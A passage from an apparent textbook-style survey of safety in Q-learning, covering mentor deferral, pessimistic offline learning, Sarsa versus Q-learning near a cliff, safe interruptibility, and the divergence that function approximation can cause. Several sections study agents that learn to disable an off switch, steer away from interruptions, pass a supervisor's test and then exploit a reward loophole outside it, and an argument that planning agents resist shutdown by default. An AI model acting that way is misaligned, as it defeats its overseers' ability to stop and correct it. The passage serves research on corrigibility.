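Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring tends to zero and its expected return is, in the long run, at least as high as what the mentor would get from the same position. They assume that rewards far enough in the future carry negligible weight, and that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers.

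Mentee can learn only a finite amount, because its initial uncertainty is finite. Its probability of deferring to the mentor must therefore approach zero, since otherwise it would keep gaining information without limit. As the expected information gain shrinks, Mentee's predictions of the reward from the mentor's policy become accurate. If it then expected less reward from its own choices, it would switch to the mentor's policy.

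The experiment used a 10×10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, because poor generalisation could still lead it to destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs. Mentee's guarantee would still hold if that happened, because it compares returns only from the agent's present position, as asymptotic optimality does.

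The mentor also has to be trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues argue that a mentor who acts can be safer than one who only vetoes, because people often avoid dangerous sequences of actions by sticking to familiar ones, even if they wouldn't recognise the danger when the agent proposed it. If people can recognise the danger, Cohen and colleagues consider a veto better because it interferes less.

### Deciding when to ask

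An agent that can't calculate expected information gain needs a simpler rule for when to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues list several from earlier work, including asking when the highest and lowest Q-values in a state are close together, when a very low reward is likely, or when no familiar state resembles the current one. A rule based on the gap between Q-values can fail in the states where help matters most. If the delivery robot has never tried proceeding and the Q-value for that action starts at 100, it is about 90 higher than the Q-value for waiting, and the robot doesn't ask because the gap is so large.

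Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent has to ask for help. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product over all rounds. This standard is demanding because a 1% risk per round leaves about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't constantly ask for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

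The result is more encouraging if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and advice for one situation also applies to similar ones. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help can then tend to zero, and so can its shortfall compared with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 work on irreversible dynamics extends this to MDPs with traps, where the agent's total shortfall and total number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

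A tabular agent doesn't generalize between similar states, so it has to ask the mentor about each one separately. The delivery robot needs to ask only once in P, where it sees the mentor wait and does the same from then on. Cohen and colleagues describe work by Vanessa Kosoy on an agent of this kind, which takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, the agent's total loss stays finite. A milder version gives untried actions a low value instead of ruling them out.

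### Why a low value can replace a visit

Pessimism means giving poorly covered pairs a low value until evidence raises it. It can replace full coverage with a much weaker condition. Suppose that training covers some pairs fully and never updates the rest, and that:

- the entry for every uncovered pair is below its optimal value;
- the covered pairs include every pair that some optimal policy uses when it begins in one of the start states.

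The greedy policy is then optimal from those start states. The proof compares the final table, Q̂, with the optimal values, Q*. Let V̂(s) be the largest entry of Q̂ in state s. As an earlier section showed, the covered entries satisfy the Bellman equation and the other entries keep their initial values.

**No entry is too high.** Let d be the largest amount by which any entry of Q̂ exceeds the corresponding entry of Q*, and suppose that d is positive. This excess must occur at a covered pair, because the uncovered entries are all too low. Both tables satisfy the Bellman equation there, so the excess is at most γd, as in the earlier proof that the equation has only one solution. But γd is less than d, which is a contradiction, so Q̂ never exceeds Q*.

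**The values along the optimal route are correct.** The route consists of the states that the optimal policy can reach from the start states. Let g be the largest amount by which Q̂ underestimates the policy's action in any of these states. Each of these actions is covered and leads only to states on the route. There, V̂ is at least as high as the entry for the policy's action, so it is too low by at most g. After discounting, Q̂ underestimates each of the policy's actions on the route by at most γg. This gives g ≤ γg, so g can't be positive, because γ < 1. No entry is too high either, so V̂ equals V* in all these states, including the start states.

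**The greedy policy stays where the values are correct.** In a state where V̂ = V*, the greedy action has an entry equal to V*. It can't be an uncovered action, because those entries are all below their optimal values. It must also be an optimal action, since its entry is no higher than its true value. Because it is covered and its entry is exactly right, V̂ must equal V* in every state it can lead to. The same reasoning applies at the next step, and at every step after that. ∎

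"Below" can be relaxed to "no higher than" if ties go to the action of the optimal policy used in the proof. Without this tie-breaking rule, the agent could follow an uncovered entry that happens to be exactly right into a part of the environment where the table is useless.

For the delivery robot, the optimal policy drives in W and waits in P, and the careful driver's records cover both pairs. The designer only has to give "proceed" in P a low enough initial value. The worst possible return, from a reward of −100 at every step, is −100 × 10 = −1,000, so an initial value of −1,000 is certainly low enough. The robot then waits, even if she subtracts 1 from every reward, which made it drive at people when the initial value was zero.

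Premise 2 of the alignment argument can therefore be much weaker. Training has to cover only the state-action pairs an optimal policy would use, and if that policy is safe, covering them needn't conflict with premise 4. But the conclusion then applies only to the start states and the states the greedy policy reaches from them. If somebody places the robot in an unfamiliar state, the table may be wrong there.

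### Learning from a finite set of records

Real records are finite, so even covered pairs can have misleading values. In the version of the example where people usually jump aside, ten tries at proceeding may well hit nobody. Proceeding then appears to earn 1 on average, compared with 0 for waiting.

Pessimistic Q-learning deals with this by subtracting a penalty from the observed average reward, and the penalty shrinks as the number of tries grows. Hoeffding's inequality gives a suitable size. If rewards span a range of 101, the true average is at least the observed average minus 153/√n, with 99% confidence, where n is the number of tries. After ten harmless tries, this lower bound is 1 − 48 = −47, well below the value of waiting if the records contain many examples of waiting. Proceeding would rank higher only after more than 23,000 harmless tries in a row, and the chance of that is effectively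 zero.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bound the amount of data that such a method needs. They consider episodes of fixed length in an environment with S states. Their coverage measure, C, is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a pair and how often that pair appears in the records. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a sufficient number of recorded steps is:

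(episode length)⁶ × S × C/tolerance²

A variant with less noisy updates reduces the sixth power to a fourth power when the tolerance is small, which matches the best any method can do. The earlier bounds for ordinary Q-learning contain the factor 1/μ_min, which is infinite if any pair is missing from the data. These bounds contain S × C instead. C is 1 if the records come from a driver who already acts optimally, even if they contain no collisions.

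Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method for neural networks, lowers the values of actions outside the distribution of the data. With the careful driver's records, it can lower the value of proceeding without anybody trying the action. Batch-constrained Q-learning restricts the agent to actions that resemble those in the records. Lim and colleagues point out that neither method guarantees safety by itself, because the records may include unsafe behaviour. If a reckless driver produced the data and the reward doesn't penalise collisions, the agent may learn to drive recklessly.

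### What pessimism gives up

A pessimistic agent can miss good options. Suppose the robot could sound a horn in P, which would make the person step aside and let the robot earn its usual 1 point. The careful driver never used the horn, so the robot doesn't use it either. The loss is small here because the optimal value in W would rise only from 9.991 to 10. But an untried action could lead to something far better than anything in the records, and a pessimistic agent would never find it.

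In CartPole, Lim and colleagues found that conservative Q-learning kept the pole close to vertical in several settings but earned low scores, and its value estimates were often too low. Their own method had similar trouble when it had to estimate the safe policy. Caution lowered the performance of both methods, while some less cautious methods did better by extrapolating beyond the data.

The loss is limited, however. If every untried entry equals the worst possible return and the covered values are accurate, the greedy policy does at least as well as any policy whose pairs the records fully cover. A pessimistic agent can therefore combine the best parts of several drivers' behaviour, but it doesn't try anything that none of them did. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the possible gains compare with the possible harm. Losing a few seconds by not using a horn seems minor for a robot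 that might injure people, but the same caution would defeat the purpose of a system that searches for new medicines in a simulator.

The proof also requires a true lower bound. When the designer knows the range of the rewards, she can calculate one without knowing which actions are dangerous. If she has the range wrong, the bound may be false. In the earlier speeding example, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and happens once in 10,000 tries, and the robot has sped 3,000 times without one. If the designer knows about the penalty, the 99% lower bound on the reward for speeding is about −276. If she thinks that rewards run only from 0 to 1.1, the bound is 1.07, and speeding still looks better than driving normally, which has a reward of 1.

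Even with the correct range, speeding still ranks higher by 0.1 if the records contain 3,000 tries each of speeding and normal driving. The penalty depends on how much evidence there is for an action, and there is equally little for both, so each receives a penalty of about 277. Normal driving would rank higher only if the records contained much more of it.

Pessimism can also hide a mistake in the reward. If the designer forgot about pedestrians, "proceed" in P would earn the usual 1 point. A pessimistic agent with the careful driver's records would still wait, because those records contain no evidence that proceeding earns points. Its good behaviour comes from the driver's values, which are missing from the reward. If somebody later added records from a less careful driver, the agent could learn that proceeding earns more.

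### Warnings from past failures

Treating every unfamiliar action as dangerous is a blunt form of caution. If accidents have already happened, an agent can use them to learn what danger looks like. Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, train a second model alongside the Q-values. It learns from states that came shortly before a catastrophe and from states that didn't, and it estimates the probability that a catastrophe is near. The agent subtracts a multiple of this estimate from its Q-learning target:

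r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − w × danger(s′)

The number w determines how strongly the warning counts. The penalty lowers the value of actions that lead towards danger before the agent reaches a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues report that the penalty helped agents with neural networks avoid repeating catastrophes in simple test problems and improved their scores in several Atari games. They also give an upper bound on the return the agent can lose by pursuing the altered objective.

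In Ji and Filieri's *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent summarises its experience in a small model of the environment. If the risk of breaking a safety rule in this model is too high, an algorithm extracts a counterexample, a minimal part of the model that shows how the violation can happen. The agent then trains in a simulation of that part before it returns to the real task. In preliminary experiments, this reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of about 40% compared with standard Q-learning and its neural-network version, with comparable rewards.

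Unlike the rare-event simulator described earlier, neither method requires the designer to know the probability of an accident in advance, but both need accidents or at least records of them. This can be reasonable if the failures are minor, happened in a simulator, or involved only expendable machines.

A tabular agent can use a past accident to predict danger only in the exact state where it happened. To predict danger in a new state, the model has to use features that the two states share. If all the recorded accidents involve pedestrians, it may give a high danger score to a cyclist, who looks much like a pedestrian, and a low one to an open manhole.

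## What Q-learning ignores: its own exploration and human interruptions

Premise 5 of the alignment argument is that after training, the agent acts greedily in the environment it trained in. Every Q-learning update also assumes that the agent will act greedily from the next step onwards. But during training the agent often makes random exploratory moves, and a person may override it. Q-learning's values account for neither. This is a weakness near a cliff, where a random move can send the agent over the edge, but it also means that the agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions.

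### Two targets

Sarsa is an algorithm that differs from Q-learning in one term. Its name spells out what it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the targets are:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose the delivery robot has accurate values, drives into P, and then randomly chooses to proceed. Q-learning's target for the drive is 1 + 0.9 × 8.992 = 9.093, as if the robot had waited. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.9 × (−91.008) = −80.907. The collision penalty affects Sarsa's target for the drive, but in Q-learning it affects only the target for proceeding.

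Sarsa is therefore an on-policy method: it learns the value of the policy that chooses its actions, exploration included. If that policy is GLIE, so that exploration fades without ever stopping, Sarsa's table also converges to Q*. If exploration continues at a constant rate, the table converges instead to the values of the best policy available to an agent that has to keep exploring at that rate. Singh and colleagues prove this for policies that choose each action with a fixed probability according to its rank, which includes ε-greedy choice. They admit that this setup is somewhat self-contradictory, because the step sizes shrink to zero and the agent keeps exploring when it can no longer learn from what it finds.

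### Cliff walking

Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and SARSA on a grid with the start in the bottom-left corner, the goal in the bottom-right and a cliff in the cells between them. Each move earns an undiscounted reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, according to the online notes *SARSA vs Q-Learning*, so the shortest route goes up one cell, along the cliff edge for eleven moves and down to the goal, for a return of −13. A route along the top row takes 17 moves.

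With ε = 0.1 and four directions, the agent makes any particular wrong move on 2.5% of steps. The edge route has eleven cells where one wrong move causes a fall. The chance of getting past all of them is about 0.975¹¹, or 76%, so roughly one attempt in four fails. The agent then has to start again, and falls lower its score by about 32 points per episode on average, compared with 13 points for the walk. A fall from the top row would take several wrong moves.

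Sutton and Barto ran both methods for 500 episodes with ε fixed at 0.1. Q-learning learned the values of the edge route but occasionally fell off. Sarsa learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward per episode. They add that if ε gradually fell to zero, both methods would settle on the edge route.

Both methods' estimates near the cliff are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. Q-learning estimates the value of each move assuming the agent will make no more random moves, while Sarsa assumes the agent will keep making them.

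### When each answer is better

The edge route is the right one to learn if the agent trains in a simulator, where falls do no harm, and then acts greedily in a world that matches the simulator. Sarsa's detour is better if the agent learns on a real cliff or if the designer leaves some exploration on after training.

The delivery robot faces a similar choice if the crowded street from the earlier example pays 1.2 per step and the quiet street still pays 1. A person steps into the path after one drive in ten on the crowded street and one in a thousand on the quiet one. With the robot exploring at ε = 0.1 in both states, the two methods converge to these values:

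| Method | Quiet street | Crowded street | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10.907 | 11.009 | crowded |
| Sarsa | 9.797 | 9.464 | quiet |

While exploring, the Q-learning robot hits somebody about once in 230 steps and the Sarsa robot about once in 3,400. If the designer then sets the exploration rate ε to zero, neither hits anybody, and the Q-learning robot earns about 10% more reward. Under the designer's rewards, the crowded street is worth its risk only when ε is below about 2.5%.

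Which of two actions is better can depend on how much the agent explores, even when both look safe. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which one action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9 to an agent that never explores. If the agent makes exploratory choices half the time, the values become 58.6 and 58.8.

Coverage still conflicts with safety under Sarsa. The algorithm steers the robot away from places where a random action is dangerous, but only after the robot has taken enough random actions to learn where those places are.

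Q-learning accounts for some kinds of accident. If the agent's wheels slip on one step in ten, the slips are part of the transition probabilities, and Q-learning will learn to keep away from the edge. It ignores a disturbance only if the disturbance replaces the agent's chosen action with another and the update credits the outcome to the action carried out. Human interruptions can be of either kind.

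### A robot that people stop when it rains

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, for a reward of 0. Working outside then earns only 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from these interruptions will stay inside and sort. It will do this even though the designer wanted boxes carried in and the person only wanted to protect the robot from the rain.

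Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption act through the robot's own actions. When a person presses the button, the robot temporarily follows a fixed interruption policy, such as driving back inside. If its usual policy is π, the probability that it takes action a in state s becomes:

θ I(s) × π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) × π(a|s)

Here π_INT is the interruption policy, and θ I(s) is the probability that the robot switches to it once someone has pressed the button. I(s) is a rule, with values between 0 and 1, for whether an interruption should begin in state s, and θ caps the probability that the robot obeys. Both are part of the robot's design, and neither is the probability that a person presses the button.

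The effect of an interruption depends on how it is carried out. If a person carries the robot indoors while it is trying to fetch a box, Q-learning treats being carried indoors as a possible result of fetching boxes and lowers the value of fetching them. If the robot drives itself indoors under the interruption policy, the zero reward counts only against driving indoors, and fetching a box keeps its value of 1 plus whatever comes next.

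### Safe interruptibility

An agent is safely interruptible, roughly, if interruptions leave no lasting bias in what it learns. To define this exactly, Orseau and Armstrong suppose, at each time t in the interrupted agent's history, that the interruptions stop for good. They then compare the value, from that point on, of the best possible policy with that of the agent's own uninterrupted policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any I and any interruption policy, there is a sequence of θ rising to 1 for which the gap between these values tends to zero with probability 1.

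They prove that Q-learning meets this definition in a finite, communicating environment with bounded rewards and the usual step sizes, provided that:

- its uninterrupted policy becomes greedy in the limit;
- the interrupted agent still tries every state-action pair infinitely often.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on the convergence theorem. The reward and next state depend only on the current state and the action carried out, whoever chose it. The update target uses the value of the best next action, even if the interruption policy is about to force a different one. Interruptions therefore change how often each state-action pair is updated, but not the mean of its target. With infinitely many updates to each pair, the table converges to Q*, and the greedy policy is optimal for a world without interruptions.

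Ordinary Sarsa fails because its target includes the forced action. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, with a discount of 0.5, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying in one state. It can also earn 1 at every step by moving back and forth between two states, but in the second state an interruption forces it into an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the agent obeys at least half the interruptions, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay, which keeps it away from the state where people interrupt it. If the interruptions stopped, staying would be worth 0.2 less than moving, and further training doesn't reduce that loss.

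Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by sampling the next action in its target from the agent's own ε-greedy policy, ignoring any action forced by an interruption. They call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible too.

### A button that sometimes fails

The theorem requires the interrupted agent to keep trying every action, and an operator with a completely reliable button can prevent that. Suppose the operator interrupts the cliff-walking agent in every cell next to the cliff and makes it choose at random among the moves that don't lead over the edge. If the table starts at zero, the untried step over the edge becomes the greedy choice because every other move earns a negative reward, and the agent takes that step as soon as the operator leaves. "Proceed" became the greedy choice for the same reason when the delivery robot's designer subtracted 1 from every reward.

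Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ below 1 and let it rise slowly. At the nth visit to a state, one of their schedules uses:

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. Even if someone presses the button at every visit and I(s) is 1, the agent ignores the button with probability c′/√n and explores with probability c/√n. Both happen together with probability cc′/n. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent tries every action infinitely often, by the same lemma that proves ε = c/n to be GLIE.

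The drawback is that the button sometimes fails to interrupt the agent. With c′ = 1, it does nothing at the first visit to a state, fails 10% of the time at the hundredth visit, and fails 1% of the time at the ten-thousandth. Another schedule, with θ = 1 − c′/log t at time t, still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps if c′ = 1.

Suppose a person presses the button whenever the delivery robot enters P, and the interruption policy is to wait. If c = c′ = 1 and the robot already ranks waiting highest, it proceeds at the nth encounter with probability 1/(2n). The expected number of collisions in the first 1,000 encounters is about 3.7, the same as for a robot with ε = 1/n and no button. Setting c and c′ to 0.1 cuts this to 0.037, but the robot then collects evidence about proceeding 100 times more slowly.

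Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee. Under their argument, the button can be more reliable if exploration fades more slowly, because only the product of the two probabilities has to have an infinite sum. But the button can't work every time in P, because the robot would then never proceed. The theorem's conditions therefore keep interruptions from affecting what the agent learns, but they also make the interruptions less protective than intended.

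### Learning from somebody else's interruptions

When several agents learn together, one can learn from interruptions to another. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam's controls still work, but he is afraid to use them, even when there is snow on the road.

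In a group, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and their behaviour may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define success without reference to an optimal policy. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires that the agents keep trying every joint action in every state and that the probabilities of the next update, given the current tables, state and actions, don't depend on θ.

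Q-learning satisfies this if each agent observes every agent's actions and stores a value for every combination of them. It can fail if each agent stores values only for its own actions. In one counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if their choices match, and nothing otherwise. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. If the second agent currently prefers 1, it chooses 0 with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ), which is also the first agent's chance of a reward for choosing 0. The more reliable the interruption button is, the lower the value the first agent learns for 0.

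The remedy is to signal every agent when an interruption has affected any of them, so that they can all skip the update for that step. Skipping data is often dangerous. For example, deleting every drive that ended in P would bias the delivery robot's estimates. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that skipping is harmless here because the interruption comes before the outcome and doesn't depend on it.

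Coverage also takes longer with m agents, because all of them may have to explore and ignore the button at the same time. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose replacing √n in both schedules with the mth root of n. This looks like a mistake, because for a single agent it gives ε = c/n and θ = 1 − c′/n, and the probability of exploring while ignoring the button, cc′/n², has a finite sum. The (2m)th root makes their argument work and matches Orseau and Armstrong's schedules when m = 1. With two cars, this is the fourth root, so if c′ = 1, each button still fails 10% of the time at the ten-thousandth visit.

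### The off switch and the whisky

An interruption is one of many ways the action an agent takes can differ from the one its policy chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model them all by adding a rule to the MDP that determines the action taken from the agent's policy and current state. The rule can represent a supervisor, a hardware fault or damage the agent has done to itself.

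They prove that Q-learning still converges to the optimal values of the unmodified environment if it visits every state-action pair infinitely often. They also warn that ε-greedy action selection no longer guarantees those visits, because the rule may block exploratory actions.

They tested this on two small grids adapted from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first detours to disable its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct route. Drinking it earns a small reward, but a random action then replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time, which makes the goal hard to reach.

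| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Safe Sarsa | no | yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

An evolution strategy tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most total reward, so it takes account of anything that affects the reward. Q-learning leaves the off switch alone because it calculates its values as if nobody will stop it, so a detour to disable the switch would gain nothing. It drinks the whisky because it calculates its values as if it will walk straight to the goal afterwards. Safe Sarsa behaves in the same way even though it is on-policy, so what matters is whether the target uses the action carried out or the one the policy would choose.

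The designer can get good behaviour on both grids by choosing which action the updates use for each disturbance. If the whisky agent's updates use the action it intended, the stumbling becomes part of the environment and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. For the off switch, the updates should use the action carried out. The designer has to make this choice in advance for every kind of disturbance, which requires knowing which ones are damage and which are legitimate control.

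The off-switch experiment also shows how far practice can be from the limit. With step sizes of 1/n, the agents were extremely slow to learn how bad it is to stay stopped until the end of an episode, so Langlois and Everitt used a constant step size of 0.1. Some Safe Sarsa runs then fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it, probably because the step size was constant.

Ordinary Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. An appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* gives an example in which an agent chooses between an action worth 2, an action worth −2, and a third that earns 1 and returns the agent to the same choice. A supervisor replaces the third action with the one worth −2, but only if the policy chooses the third with certainty. With a discount of 0.9, the third action is worth at least 2.8 as long as the agent is less than certain to choose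 it. A greedy agent should therefore always choose it, but then the third action's value drops to −0.8 and the action worth 2 is better, so no policy is greedy with respect to its own values.

### Getting caught

In their third experiment, Langlois and Everitt study a reward with a loophole. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the loophole earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the loophole there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which earns −3.

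All 100 training runs of each method produced the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task:

| Policy | Preferred setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended by the designer | reality | complete | complete | 1.8 |
| Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | reality | exploit | try to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | simulation | exploit | try to exploit | 0.6 |
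| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning earns the least reward because it keeps trying to exploit the loophole in reality and getting caught. Ordinary Sarsa also tries this if it ends up in reality, but it has learned that going there usually ends badly. The evolution strategy behaves well in the test but exploits the loophole outside it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the fault in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

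This result is mixed for the alignment argument because a Q-learner learns neither to deceive this supervisor nor to behave well. If the supervisor leaves, it actually exploits the loophole and gets a reward of 3.

The same thing happens if the delivery robot's designer forgot about pedestrians, so that "proceed" in P earns the usual 1 point. A person might press the button at every encounter for years. Each press is good evidence that driving at people is wrong, but Q-learning discards it, and the robot still ranks proceeding highest. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct, in which case interruptions contain nothing the agent needs to learn.

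### Indifference and its limits

A safely interruptible Q-learner is indifferent to its off switch, so it would not act to protect it. If the shortest route to the goal ran over the button that disables the switch, the agent would take it. It also would not prepare to be stopped. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. The robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent whose values assume no further interruptions would start a long job at 1:59. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

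The theorem for Q-learning also covers only the limit of infinite training, in a finite environment where every state can be reached from every other. It doesn't bound the bias after a million steps, and it doesn't apply where a trap can end exploration. Orseau and Armstrong extend safe interruptibility to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. The extension holds only in a weaker sense, where the average gap from optimal behaviour tends to zero.

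The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one part of corrigibility. A corrigible agent recognises that it may be flawed and helps its operators to correct or replace it. Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, distinguishes safe changes to an agent's values (corrigibility) from safe changes to its policy (interruptibility).

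All these results for Q-learning concern a bias that an agent could learn from past interruptions. An agent that can reason about its situation might resist interruption even if it has never been interrupted. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on building agents that allow people to shut them down, argues that an agent which plans by consequences will resist shutdown by default once it understands that being switched off would leave its goals unfulfilled. A tabular Q-learner can't make that inference, because its table contains only values for states and actions, and its updates are calculated as if its choices will always be carried out.

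## When the table is replaced by a neural network

Premise 6 of the alignment argument is that the agent stores its action-values in a table. Few practical agents can do this. A camera with only 100 black-and-white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different images, or about 10³⁰. At a billion images per second, an agent would need 40 trillion years to see each of them once.

Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, such as a neural network, that calculates the value of each state-action pair from a description of that pair. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights. It gives the agent an estimate for every pair, including those it has never tried. But each update to the weights changes many values at once, and the convergence proof no longer holds.

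### One update changes many values

The simplest case is linear. The designer describes each pair by a list of numbers, its features φ(s,a), and the estimate is a weighted sum of them:

Q(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + θ₂φ₂(s,a) + …

After each step, the agent calculates the usual Q-learning target and adjusts all the weights:

θ ← θ + α × [target − Q(s,a)] × φ(s,a)

This update also changes the value of every pair whose features overlap with those of the pair just tried. The overlap of two pairs is the sum of the products of their matching features, and the other pair's value changes by α × error × overlap. A table is a special case where each pair has a feature of its own, so the overlap between different pairs is zero.

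Suppose the delivery robot hits a pedestrian, and the update lowers the value of proceeding there by 50. If each state-action pair has an overlap of 1 with itself, and proceeding when a cyclist is ahead has an overlap of 0.8 with the pedestrian case, the update also lowers the value of proceeding towards the cyclist by 40, though the robot has never met one. If driving over an open manhole has an overlap of 0.1 with the pedestrian case, its value falls by only 5. Generalisation can therefore replace some dangerous visits. The Mars rovers that judged ground before driving onto it relied on the same idea, though they did not use Q-learning.

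Shared features can also erase a distinction that matters. Suppose the robot's features leave out whether a person is in the path, so that "drive" in W and "proceed" in P are both described as "drive forward" and share one estimate, x. If a fraction f of the forward moves happens in P, the average reward for driving forward is 1 − 101f. As long as this average is positive, x converges to 10(1 − 101f). Waiting is then worth 0.9x, which is less than x, so the robot drives forward even when a person is in the path.

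More collisions don't correct this. Even if the robot proceeds in 95% of encounters, f is just under one in a thousand, x is 9.04 and waiting is worth 8.14. The greedy policy is still wrong, even though the reward is correct and the robot tries every state-action pair infinitely often.

With a table and suitable step sizes, visit frequencies affect how fast the entries converge but not their limits, whereas here they determine the value of x. If more than one forward move in 101 happened in P, x would be negative and the robot would wait. A designer could arrange this in a simulator, but a robot that could also park in W for a reward of 0 would then park and never deliver anything. To get both decisions right, the designer has to give the robot features that distinguish P from W.

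### A weight that grows without limit

The estimates in that example at least converge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy to show that estimates may not converge at all. State 1 leads to state 2, which usually leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so both states are worth zero. The agent has a single weight, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w, so w = 0 gives the correct values exactly.

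Suppose that training updates only state 1, with a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. The target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is always further from zero than the estimate:

| Update | w before | Target for state 1 | w after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.52 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 3.528 | 2.744 |
| 4 | 2.744 | 4.939 | 3.842 |

After 20 updates, w is about 837. Each update moves the estimate for state 1 towards its target, but increasing w also raises the estimate for state 2, which raises the target. In general, each update changes w by α(2γ − 1)w, so w grows whenever γ is above 1/2.

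The tabular proof relies on the Bellman operator shrinking the largest error, and the operator still does so here. It changes the estimates from w and 2w to 1.8w for both states, which reduces the largest error from 2w to 1.8w. But no single weight can represent equal, nonzero values for the two states. If the agent fits state 1 exactly, its new weight is 1.8w and its estimate for state 2 becomes 3.6w, so the approximation adds more error than the Bellman operator removed.

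This can happen when function approximation is combined with bootstrapping (learning from the agent's own estimates) and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. In this example, removing any one of the three stops the growth. With a table, state 2 would keep its initial value of 2 and state 1 would settle at 1.8, which is wrong but finite. If the agent used the actual return of zero as its target instead of its own estimate, each update would halve w.

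With on-policy data, the agent would update state 2 several times for each update of state 1. If state 2 always leads back to itself, each of its updates multiplies w by 0.8. Two updates of state 2 and one of state 1 then multiply w by 1.4 × 0.8² = 0.896, so w shrinks towards zero. With equal numbers of updates, the factor is 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12 and w still grows.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an earlier example, which Leemon Baird published in 1995. In it, five outer states all lead to one inner state, and the states are sampled equally often during training. The weights of linear Q-learning then grow without bound. The survey contrasts this with the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which also used function approximation and learned from its own estimates, but took its data from the policy it was evaluating.

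In a two-state example from *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the exact weight is also zero, and off-policy updates again push the weight away from it. The notes cite experiments from 2021 in which neural networks had this problem even after some pre-training. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) use a linear approximation to a neural network's update to study when the update still shrinks the largest error. They used this analysis to build an algorithm that learned stably on simulated control tasks without the usual stabilising tricks.

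### Stable learning and the right answer

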